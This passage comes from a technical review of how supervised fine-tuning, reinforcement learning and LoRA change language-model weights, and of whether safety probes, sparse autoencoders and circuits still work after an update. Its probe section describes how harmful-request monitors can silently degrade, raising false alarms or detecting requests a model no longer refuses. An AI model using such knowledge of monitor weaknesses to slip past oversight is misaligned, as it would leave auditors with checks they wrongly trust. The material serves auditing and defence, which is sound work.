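| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The choice of test barely changes the figure for DeepSeekMath but changes the figures for the other four models by 24 to 28 points, so no single correction can convert the old figures into the new ones.

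### Where supervised fine-tuning moves the weights

SFT changes most stored weights, but by different amounts. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models and measured how far the attention matrices moved in each layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the norm of the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. These are absolute norms, and they exclude the MLP matrices, which hold a large share of a layer's weights.

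They suggest that the training signal weakens on its way back from the output to the early layers. This may be part of the reason, but Adam largely compensates for differences in gradient size, so a weak signal wouldn't by itself produce small steps.

In the Tibetan study, the input and output embeddings moved most in both stages, followed by the gate matrices of the MLPs in the middle and later layers. (A gate is an extra MLP matrix that controls how much of each expanded entry passes through.) A model learning a new language would plausibly adjust its token vectors, but Chen, Lai and colleagues didn't scale their norms by matrix size. Embedding matrices are among the largest in the model, so they could have ranked first even if their individual entries moved no more than the rest. Relative norms would help, as would separate figures for the rows that belong to Tibetan tokens.

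Wu and colleagues found a different pattern in 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on mathematics. SFT changed the output embeddings considerably but left most of the input embeddings unchanged. The two studies measured change differently, one by counting changed entries and the other by taking norms. The data probably matters too, because mathematical text consists largely of tokens the model already handles well.

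### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues started the dispute by comparing public checkpoints from before and after RL, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix.

They concluded that RL trains a small subnetwork. To test this, they repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The resulting models did as well as the fully trained models or better, averaging 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems. More than 90% of their weights also matched those of the fully trained models to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The test scores are better evidence than the match at 0.0001 that the frozen weights didn't need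 training. RL moves weights so little that many weights in the starting model might match as closely.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, which is a form of SFT, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from an RL run lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

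In these results, the type of data predicts how many weights change better than the label "SFT" or "RL" does. However, several comparisons use checkpoints that other teams released, so learning rates may have varied along with the data. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the learning rate was the main influence on how many weights changed per step. When they trained on answers sampled from versions of the model up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of the weights still kept their value at each step.

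Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with their precision-aware test, mostly on models trained by RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. They still found more stored weights unchanged after RL (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%), but they rejected the idea that the unchanged weights had received no gradient. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite work by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when weights were stored in 32 bits, with no gain in performance.

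### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues propose that three "gates", rather than a subnetwork, shape an RL update: a limit on its size, a preference for certain directions, and rounding.

The limit comes from the way on-policy RL works. It reweights answers that the model already gives, so each step changes the output probabilities only a little. If the KL divergence between the models before and after a step is at most K, then for small steps

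‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

Here μ measures how sharply the KL divergence rises as the weights move in the direction where it rises least. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 1, the weight difference can't exceed 0.02. With μ = 0.01 it can reach 0.2, so the limit is loose wherever the outputs are insensitive to the weights. It also applies only to a single step, not the total change. In one of their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

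The second gate is the model's pretrained structure, which Zhu and colleagues argue steers RL away from the leading singular directions, where a small change has a large effect. In the checkpoints they examined, RL left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the leading subspaces only slightly, while SFT altered both much more. They saw the same stability in models trained with DPO and in those trained with RL to use tools. Rounding to bf16 then hides many of the remaining small changes, which makes the update look sparser than it is.

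The evidence for a shared pattern comes from five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, the overlap is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in either. In the query matrix of one middle layer, this overlap averaged 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. The chance figure is high because each run changed around 60% of the weights. At that rate, 36% of all weights would change in both runs by chance. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 44% did, which is a real but modest excess.

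Rounding alone could produce some of the overlap in which weights changed across the five runs. All five started from the same weights, and in every run a small update is more likely to change the stored value of a small weight than a large one. The same problem affects the finding that RL avoids "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the leading channels are kept. Many of these are also large in the original matrix, where bf16 hides more of their movement. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, as one would expect from rounding.

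They also rotated some attention matrices and shuffled attention heads without changing the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run dropped to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on the starting weights, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of direction from that of rounding, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

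A training experiment avoids the counting problem. Zhu and colleagues used RL to train only the principal half of the weights, only the other half, or all of them. After 320 steps, the average scores on four mathematics tests were 53.8 for the principal half, 55.4 for the other half and 57.4 for all the weights. After 500 steps, they were 55.4, 56.9 and 58.6. RL therefore seems to work somewhat less well when it trains only the principal weights than when it trains only the others, though the gap of about 1.5 points is too small to show that RL depends on avoiding the principal weights.

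Runs that change the same weights may still push them in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models trained from the same base and found that the two models' changes from the base were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Unrelated changes to millions of weights would also be nearly perpendicular. So although changes become visible in some of the same places in both runs, the changes themselves have very little in common.

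### Why another study found 98% changed

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that about 98% of the weights in Qwen3-14B changed under both SFT and RL. They used checkpoints released by Maggie Huan and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues appear to have analysed too.

| Qwen3-14B version | Changed, according to Zhu and colleagues | Changed, according to Bai and colleagues |
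|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 81.2% | 97.8% |
| After RL | 31.7% | 97.8% |

The gap must arise because the teams compared different files, or the same weights at different precisions. A stricter tolerance can't explain it if both teams compared bf16 files, because the test Zhu and colleagues used already counts any difference between two bf16 numbers. But if the RL weights were in a 32-bit file, for example, an exact comparison would count tiny changes that the 0.1% test ignores.

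The study's other figures suggest a different problem, which is that the checkpoint subtracted was not the parent of any of these models. The total size of the change was almost the same for SFT (29,034) and RL (29,134), and the share of normalisation weights that changed was 55.23% in the RL model and in both of the SFT models tested. Bai and colleagues describe a recipe with a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, and training runs whose learning rates differ by a factor of 50 would be unlikely to agree so closely. Subtracting the wrong checkpoint would produce this pattern, because all the models would share a difference from it much larger than the changes made by each run. This is an inference from the published numbers. Repeating the subtraction against Qwen3-14B-Base, with every file converted to bf16, would show whether it is correct.

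For now, the 98% figure is weak evidence against the sparsity results. It also can't support the study's claim that SFT and RL change the weights to a similar extent.

The difference in learning rates also raises a question about the three-gate account, because larger steps would distort singular values and rotate subspaces more even if SFT and RL favoured the same directions. Zhu and colleagues matched this pair of models on mathematical performance, but not on the size of ΔW. Comparing SFT and RL checkpoints with equal relative norms would show how much of the contrast is due to direction.

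### Which components stay fixed

Normalisation weights are the only component that these studies consistently find more stable than the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues found little or no change in them after RL, and Wu and colleagues found almost none after either RL or SFT. Even in Bai and colleagues' figures, normalisation weights changed much less often than other weights.

This stability may be largely due to bf16 rounding. Normalisation weights typically start training at 1, where the next bf16 number up is 1.0078. A weight still at 1 has to rise by about 0.0039 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that would take roughly 3,900 typical Adam steps in the same direction. Checking whether the normalisation weights stayed fixed requires the fp32 copy from training.

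Studies agree less about the rest of the model. Early attention layers moved least during SFT in OLMo-2, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's changes were spread fairly evenly across layers. Embeddings stayed mostly fixed in the mathematics models but moved a great deal in the Tibetan one. A component that was stable in one training run may therefore not be stable in another.

### How LoRA's changes differ

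With LoRA, the weight change ΔW = BA has at most r non-zero singular values, where r is the adapter's rank. A low-rank change can still alter every weight. For example, adding 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a change of rank 1, while adding 0.001 to only the 4,096 diagonal entries is a change of rank 4,096.

LoRA usually changes nearly every entry within a few directions, while RL on the full set of weights tends to change few entries across many directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank in each of four models. Scattered rounding errors also raise the rank, so this doesn't prove the models needed thousands of directions. The share of ‖ΔW‖² that comes from the largest singular values is more informative. For LoRA, ΔW is more accurate when calculated directly from B and A, because merging them into bf16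 weights can round away part of the change.

A strong change in a few directions can give a matrix new leading singular vectors. Chen, Shang and Liu cite 2024 work by Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA training produced "intruder dimensions", which are leading singular vectors that were not among those of the pretrained matrix. By contrast, the leading singular vectors stayed almost intact in the RL checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues examined. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of LoRA. That would require comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data at the same level of performance.

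Restricting updates to a few directions doesn't seem to hurt RL much. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in RL even at rank 1. They also expected further gains from variants such as PiSSA, which starts its thin matrices from the leading singular directions of the weight matrix. Zhu and colleagues predicted the opposite and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and its training often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. A smaller test on a Llama model gave similar results.

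This fits their view that RL works best away from the leading directions. But PiSSA starts with larger values in B and A than LoRA does, so the same learning rate may produce a larger change in W. A test that matched the size of ΔW would be fairer here too.

### What the size of a change can't show

Weights can change a lot without affecting the output, as in the example of the two-weight model. The rotations Zhu and colleagues used are an extreme case, since a random rotation produces a relative norm of about 141% in each matrix it alters.

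A small weight difference can matter a great deal if it acts on directions that are common in the layer's inputs. A layer multiplies its input x by W, so the update contributes ΔWx. In the two-by-two example, adding 0.3 to the bottom-left entry changes the output by 0.3 times the input's first coordinate, so it has no effect when that coordinate is zero. The norm of ΔW treats all input directions equally, although real text uses some far more than others. With a sample of relevant prompts, an engineer can instead measure ‖ΔWx‖/‖W₀x‖, which shows how much the update changes that layer's output on those prompts.

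The layers that move most aren't necessarily the most useful ones to train. In the OLMo-2 study, the last layers moved furthest, but Zhao and colleagues got better results by training other layers. When they applied LoRA to only one fifth of the layers, away from both the first and the last, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% with LoRA on every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. To find out whether the weights that moved also caused forgetting, an engineer has to restore their original values and test the model again.

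## Checking whether features, probes and circuits survive fine-tuning

Auditors often use tools that rely on a model's activations. A probe may detect harmful requests, a sparse autoencoder may identify the concepts active in a layer, and a circuit diagram may show which attention heads carry out a task. Each is made for one checkpoint. When the developer updates the model, the auditor can't tell from the size of the weight difference whether the tools still work, and so has to run both checkpoints on the same inputs and compare their activations.

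### Comparing activations on identical inputs

As in a forgetting test, the two models must receive exactly the same tokens, including any chat template. The auditor then takes the residual-stream vectors x and y from the same layer and position in each model and computes their cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

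Two vectors can have a high cosine and still differ noticeably. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, they are 16° apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. A few coordinates of the residual stream also have much larger values than the rest and can dominate the cosine. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions.

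An average cosine covers everything the model represents, but an auditor usually cares about one distinction, such as safe versus unsafe requests. Subtracting the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe prompts gives a direction for this distinction. The angle between the base model's direction and the fine-tuned model's direction measures how far it has rotated. If the direction is (4, 0) in the base model and (4, 2) after fine-tuning, the cosine is 16/(4 × 4.47) = 0.89, which is a rotation of 27°.

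Attention patterns need a different measure. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier positions, so the KL divergence applies. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) computed the divergence of the fine-tuned pattern from the pretrained one at each position, then averaged over positions and test inputs. A head that moves from a 0.9/0.1 split to 0.6/0.4 has a divergence of 0.226 nats, the same as in the yes-or-no example in the background section.

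Their layer averages were roughly 0 to 1 nat for Llama-2-7B but 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B. At an average of 7, many heads would have moved almost all of their attention to other tokens, which is surprising after two or three passes over a small dataset. The smaller model's figures are probably more reliable for ranking layers than as absolute sizes.

### How attribution patching works

These comparisons measure how much something changed, but not whether it matters for a task. Researchers test that with activation patching, in which they run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one that lacks the key information, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. Then they rerun the normal input but replace one component's output with its value from the corrupted run. If the model's score for the right answer drops, that component carried information the model was using.

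A model has a very large number of connections between components, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a connection from component u to component v,

score(u → v) = | average over inputs of ( ∇L · Δa ) |.

Here L is the task score, typically the right answer's token score minus that of the best wrong answer. Δa is the change in v's input when u's output goes from corrupted to normal, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input.

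The estimate assumes that L is linear in h. Suppose instead that L = h², with h equal to 3 on the normal input and 1 on the corrupted one. Actual patching lowers L from 9 to 1, a drop of 8. The gradient at h = 3 is 6, so the estimated drop is 6 × 2 = 12. Averaging the gradient between h = 1 and h = 3 gives 4, and 4 × 2 = 8 is the exact drop. This refinement, called integrated gradients, needs several extra passes through the model.

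The formula also takes the absolute value after averaging, so a connection that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, using two datasets per task. They then used attribution patching to select the 400 most important connections for each task. When they set every other connection to zero, the models kept at least 90% of their performance.

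Because the scores are estimates, they checked the scores with real patching. Corrupting the top 400 connections cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore found connections that matter more than most, though corrupting random connections was also very harmful.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers where attention changed most were mostly different from those with the most important connections. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, according to centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same tokens relative to one another.

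The evidence for this mismatch comes mainly from layer-by-layer charts. Li and colleagues also report entropy figures, but these measure how concentrated each profile is, not whether the peaks coincide. The tasks were also narrow, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Even so, the result is a good reason to recheck more than the layers that moved most.

The important connections also help explain why training on one task damages performance on another. When the team fine-tuned a model on one kind of task and tested it on another, performance usually fell, and it tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more of these connections. Freezing the shared components during training improved performance on the second task in all nine combinations tested, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. However, freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it, which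 could account for some of the improvement. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much.

### Why a probe can survive rotation

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation (here, SFT on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model). The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person.

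The measure of success was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two unsafe prompts score 5 and 3 and two safe ones score 4 and 1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | New probe on successor |
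|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
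| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the base probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety, since 38 control directions based on unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts under distillation.

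A probe can keep working after the direction rotates because its score, w·x + b, changes only with movement along w. In the two-coordinate example, the class averages are 4 apart on the first coordinate both before and after fine-tuning. A probe that reads only that coordinate therefore works as well as before, if the spread within each class stays the same. The direction rotated because the classes also moved apart along the second coordinate, which the probe ignores. A new probe could use both coordinates and do slightly better, since the averages are now 4.47 apart. In the table, a new probe likewise beat the base probe on every successor, by 0.006 to 0.033.

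A rotation doesn't reduce AUC by much, even when the classes haven't moved further apart. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the base probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the classes, or 87% at 30°. For two normally distributed classes with equal variance, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce d to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886, but the base probe scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the base probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles.

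These results rule out a collapse but not a modest loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reported interval includes drops of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is wider.

A preliminary run included checkpoints trained only with RL. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change.

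### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUC stays the same but more prompts pass a fixed alarm threshold. Tsatsos tested the probes' default threshold on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and no more than 3% of ordinary instructions.

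On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. But the AUC for separating those prompts from toxic ones fell by at most 0.015, and it rose for two of the models. An auditor who checked only AUC would have missed that the monitor now raises many more false alarms.

The choice of prompts can affect probe performance more than the change of model does. A threshold that flagged 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank. On XSTest the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and the classifier 0.728, while on OR-Bench the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier 0.640. The probes are probably detecting, in part, alarming language rather than harmful intent.

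A probe that still works also doesn't prove that the model still behaves safely. These probes predict whether a model should refuse a request, but Tsatsos didn't test whether the models did refuse. Laubrock's results with negated statements showed that activations can contain information that the answers don't reflect, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests while a probe still identified them accurately.

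### When sparse autoencoders transfer

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of feature directions,

x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where c is a constant vector, dᵢ is the learned direction for feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. A probe needs one distinction to survive an update, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation.

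In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on base models and on their chat versions. They replaced a middle layer's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss on ordinary text rose. The table gives results for the chat models.

| Chat model | Autoencoder trained on | Rise in loss (nats) | Variance explained | Features active per token |
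|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 6.99 | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 0.06 | 79.1% | 60 |

On Mistral, the base autoencoder nearly matched the chat autoencoder on loss but explained noticeably less of the variance. On Gemma it failed completely. Its variance explained was negative, which means the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation every time. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large weight difference between the base and chat Gemma models.

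The table excludes fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the start-of-text marker and line breaks, whose activations are extremely large. With those tokens included, the base autoencoder explained only 32% of the variance on Mistral's chat model. Training the autoencoder further on 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, close to the 69% explained by one trained from scratch for the chat model on 800 million tokens. This further training was not tried on Gemma.

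Measuring the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations takes little compute and may help predict whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model will still work after fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* (2024) tested base autoencoders on a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on code. For Mistral, the average cosine was 0.965, and the autoencoder raised the loss by 0.16 nats on the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.15 on the base model. For Gemma, the average cosine was 0.669, and the autoencoder raised the loss by 4.21 nats, compared with 0.51 on the base model. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a cut-off, but a cosine as low as Gemma's is a strong reason to expect the autoencoder to work poorly on the fine-tuned model.

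### Feature drift

An autoencoder can also reconstruct a new model's activations well with a different set of features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text increased the base autoencoders' unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%.

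They then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. The dictionary still captured much of the change, since its reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate. In one of the chat models, base-model features that had become active on harmful requests helped cause refusals.

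*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. After SFT on 2,000 examples of logical inference, activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original activations, but the autoencoder's feature activations before and after SFT had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, because each feature has a threshold and a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would help estimate the size of this effect.

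Researchers can follow drift through a whole training run by passing every checkpoint's activations through one fixed autoencoder. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the last checkpoint minus that at the first, and also tracks how often the feature is active. Both measures can stay the same even if a feature stops responding to recipes and starts responding equally often to harmful requests. Comparing the first and last checkpoints token by token would reveal this change.

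*SAE as a Crystal Ball* compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and found that most of the change was in a small subset of features.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) zeroed the features that shifted most and retested the model on mathematics, showing that these features were tied to particular abilities.

### Reused mechanisms and new ones

Two studies from 2024 did much to establish the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built. Samyak Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and argued that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper around existing abilities. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which thing has which property. They found that the attention heads responsible played the same role in three fine-tuned versions.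 These heads accounted for roughly the whole ability in Vicuna, a chat model, but Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, needed additional components to reach their full performance.

Feature studies also tend to find that fine-tuning reuses existing features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) used crosscoders, which learn one feature dictionary for both the base and fine-tuned models, and found that SFT for reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model used. But a dictionary trained only on the base model, like those in the drift study, has no entry for a new feature. Anything new would end up in the reconstruction error, which did grow in the chat models. Good reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence against new features than it appears.

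The main evidence for new mechanisms comes from reasoning models. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used attribution patching with integrated gradients to compare circuits before and after training. After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the base model's active heads and all of its MLPs, and gained many other heads. SFT on mathematical reasoning also added many heads, most of which remained to the end of training. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

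It is less certain whether the added heads do the reasoning. Switching off a group of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics test from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The evidence from the paper's own SFT run is stronger, since removing about ten of the added heads reduced scores to near zero.

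The method may also overcount new heads. Park and colleagues found each circuit by contrasting a reasoning model's typical opening to an answer ("Okay, so I have this problem") with the base model's. Some of the added heads may just produce the new style of opening.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests by plain SFT, by SFT with written reasoning about each request, and by ORPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from reasoning-based SFT. This similarity is more striking because ORPO used a different set of prompts from the other two methods. The result is good evidence that the training method affects how a model computes refusal, though a different direction could come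 from the same components.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Fine-tuning all the weights adds no attention heads, so a "new" head is an existing one that has become important enough to pass a cut-off. Xu Wang and colleagues (2025, cited by Li and colleagues) found that fine-tuning on mathematics mainly reorganised the connections between components, which fits most of the evidence on both sides. The old circuit is a reasonable starting point after a light update, but an auditor should map it again after heavy training on reasoning, because the same heads may now work together differently.

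### Circuits after SFT and RL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how well SFT and RL preserve circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained to answer science questions. They learned a mask over the attention heads to find a set that controls the model's answers. The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52% of the originals. After RL, it had about 296, including 68% of the originals. In another analysis in the study, the figures were 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL. The model learned the new task faster with SFT but also forgot more.

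The circuits are so large that many heads would overlap by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. RL's overlap is 17 points above chance, and SFT's is only 6 points above. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search finds rather different heads each time. Running the search twice on the original model, with different seeds, would help distinguish these explanations.

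The RL run also started from the SFT model. If the overlap figures are right, RL must have brought back heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, but this needs confirmation. The study covers one model and leaves out the MLPs. The RL model forgot less than the SFT model even though its KL divergence from the original was larger, which complicates the idea that RL preserves more because it stays closer to the original outputs.

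### Deciding whether to reuse, recheck or retrain a probe

An auditor can reuse a probe without retesting it only if the weights and the prompt format are both unchanged. If either changes, the auditor should recheck the probe by running a few thousand labelled prompts through the updated model once. These should include benign prompts that sound harmful and prompts from sources the probe wasn't trained on, all in the format the deployed model will receive.

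Before seeing the results, the auditor sets a minimum AUC, a minimum share of harmful prompts to catch and a maximum false-alarm rate. These limits should allow for sampling error. With 1,000 benign prompts, a false-alarm rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

| Result on the new model | What to do |
|---|---|
| AUC and both rates are within the limits | Reuse the probe and its threshold |
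| AUC is within the limit, but either rate is not | Keep the probe and reset its threshold using the new model's scores, then test it on fresh prompts |
| AUC is too low, but a new probe passes on prompts it didn't train on | Retrain the probe |
| Neither the old probe nor a new one passes | Try other layers and more varied training prompts, and don't rely on a probe until one passes |

The rule leaves out the rotation angle because it poorly predicted whether probes still worked. Auditors who use individual autoencoder features as alarms should test each one in the same way, because the autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when a feature has started responding to different inputs.

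## Finding which components cause the forgetting

The component that changed most during fine-tuning didn't necessarily cause the forgetting, because a large change may affect only directions that are barely active on the old text. Measuring the changes more carefully doesn't show which ones caused the forgetting. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) maps where a model's activations changed. The map was almost identical across three training seeds (a correlation of 0.99), but the paper still labels it "correlational".

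Restoring a component's old weights after training is a quick check, but it can mislead because the other weights have adapted to the component's new ones. In the two-weight model from the background section, training might change a = 2 and b = 3 to a = 6 and b = 1, which leaves the score at 6. Restoring b alone would triple the score to 18. Repeating the training with the component frozen from the start is more reliable.

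### The freezing test

The engineer runs the ordinary fine-tuning and records forgetting (the rise in loss on old text) and new learning (the fall in loss on new text). The engineer then repeats the run from the same checkpoint, with the same data, seed and learning rate, but keeps one group of weights at its original values. The group's causal share is

share = 1 − (forgetting with the group frozen) / (forgetting in the ordinary run).

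If freezing a group reduces forgetting from 0.60 to 0.42 nats, its share of the forgetting is 30%. If new learning also falls from 0.40 to 0.38 nats, the freeze has prevented 5% of the learning. Both numbers are necessary because freezing the whole model would prevent all forgetting and all learning.

The number of frozen weights also affects forgetting. In small encoder models, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. A fair comparison between two components therefore requires freezing the same number of weights in each.

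Causal shares don't have to add up to 100%. If the damage occurs only when two components change together, freezing either one prevents it, so each has a share of 100%.

### Forgetting after training on Korean

Han, Song and Park (2026) ran this test in *A Deafening Silence*. They continued pretraining six open models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and everything else, then grouped the weights within each part by the typical size of their gradients, which the Adam optimiser estimates for every weight. They froze one group at a time.

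In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients (below 10⁻⁶) reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%. The models learned Korean as well as without freezing, or slightly better. The table compares this with freezing the same number of weights elsewhere, again starting from those with the smallest gradients.

| Model | Forgetting removed: output embeddings | Rest of the model | Input embeddings | Weights frozen (millions) |
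|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | 12.3% | same matrix | 110.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 48.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | 0.4% | −0.5% | 80.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 38.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | 4.4% | −1.0% | 176.6 |

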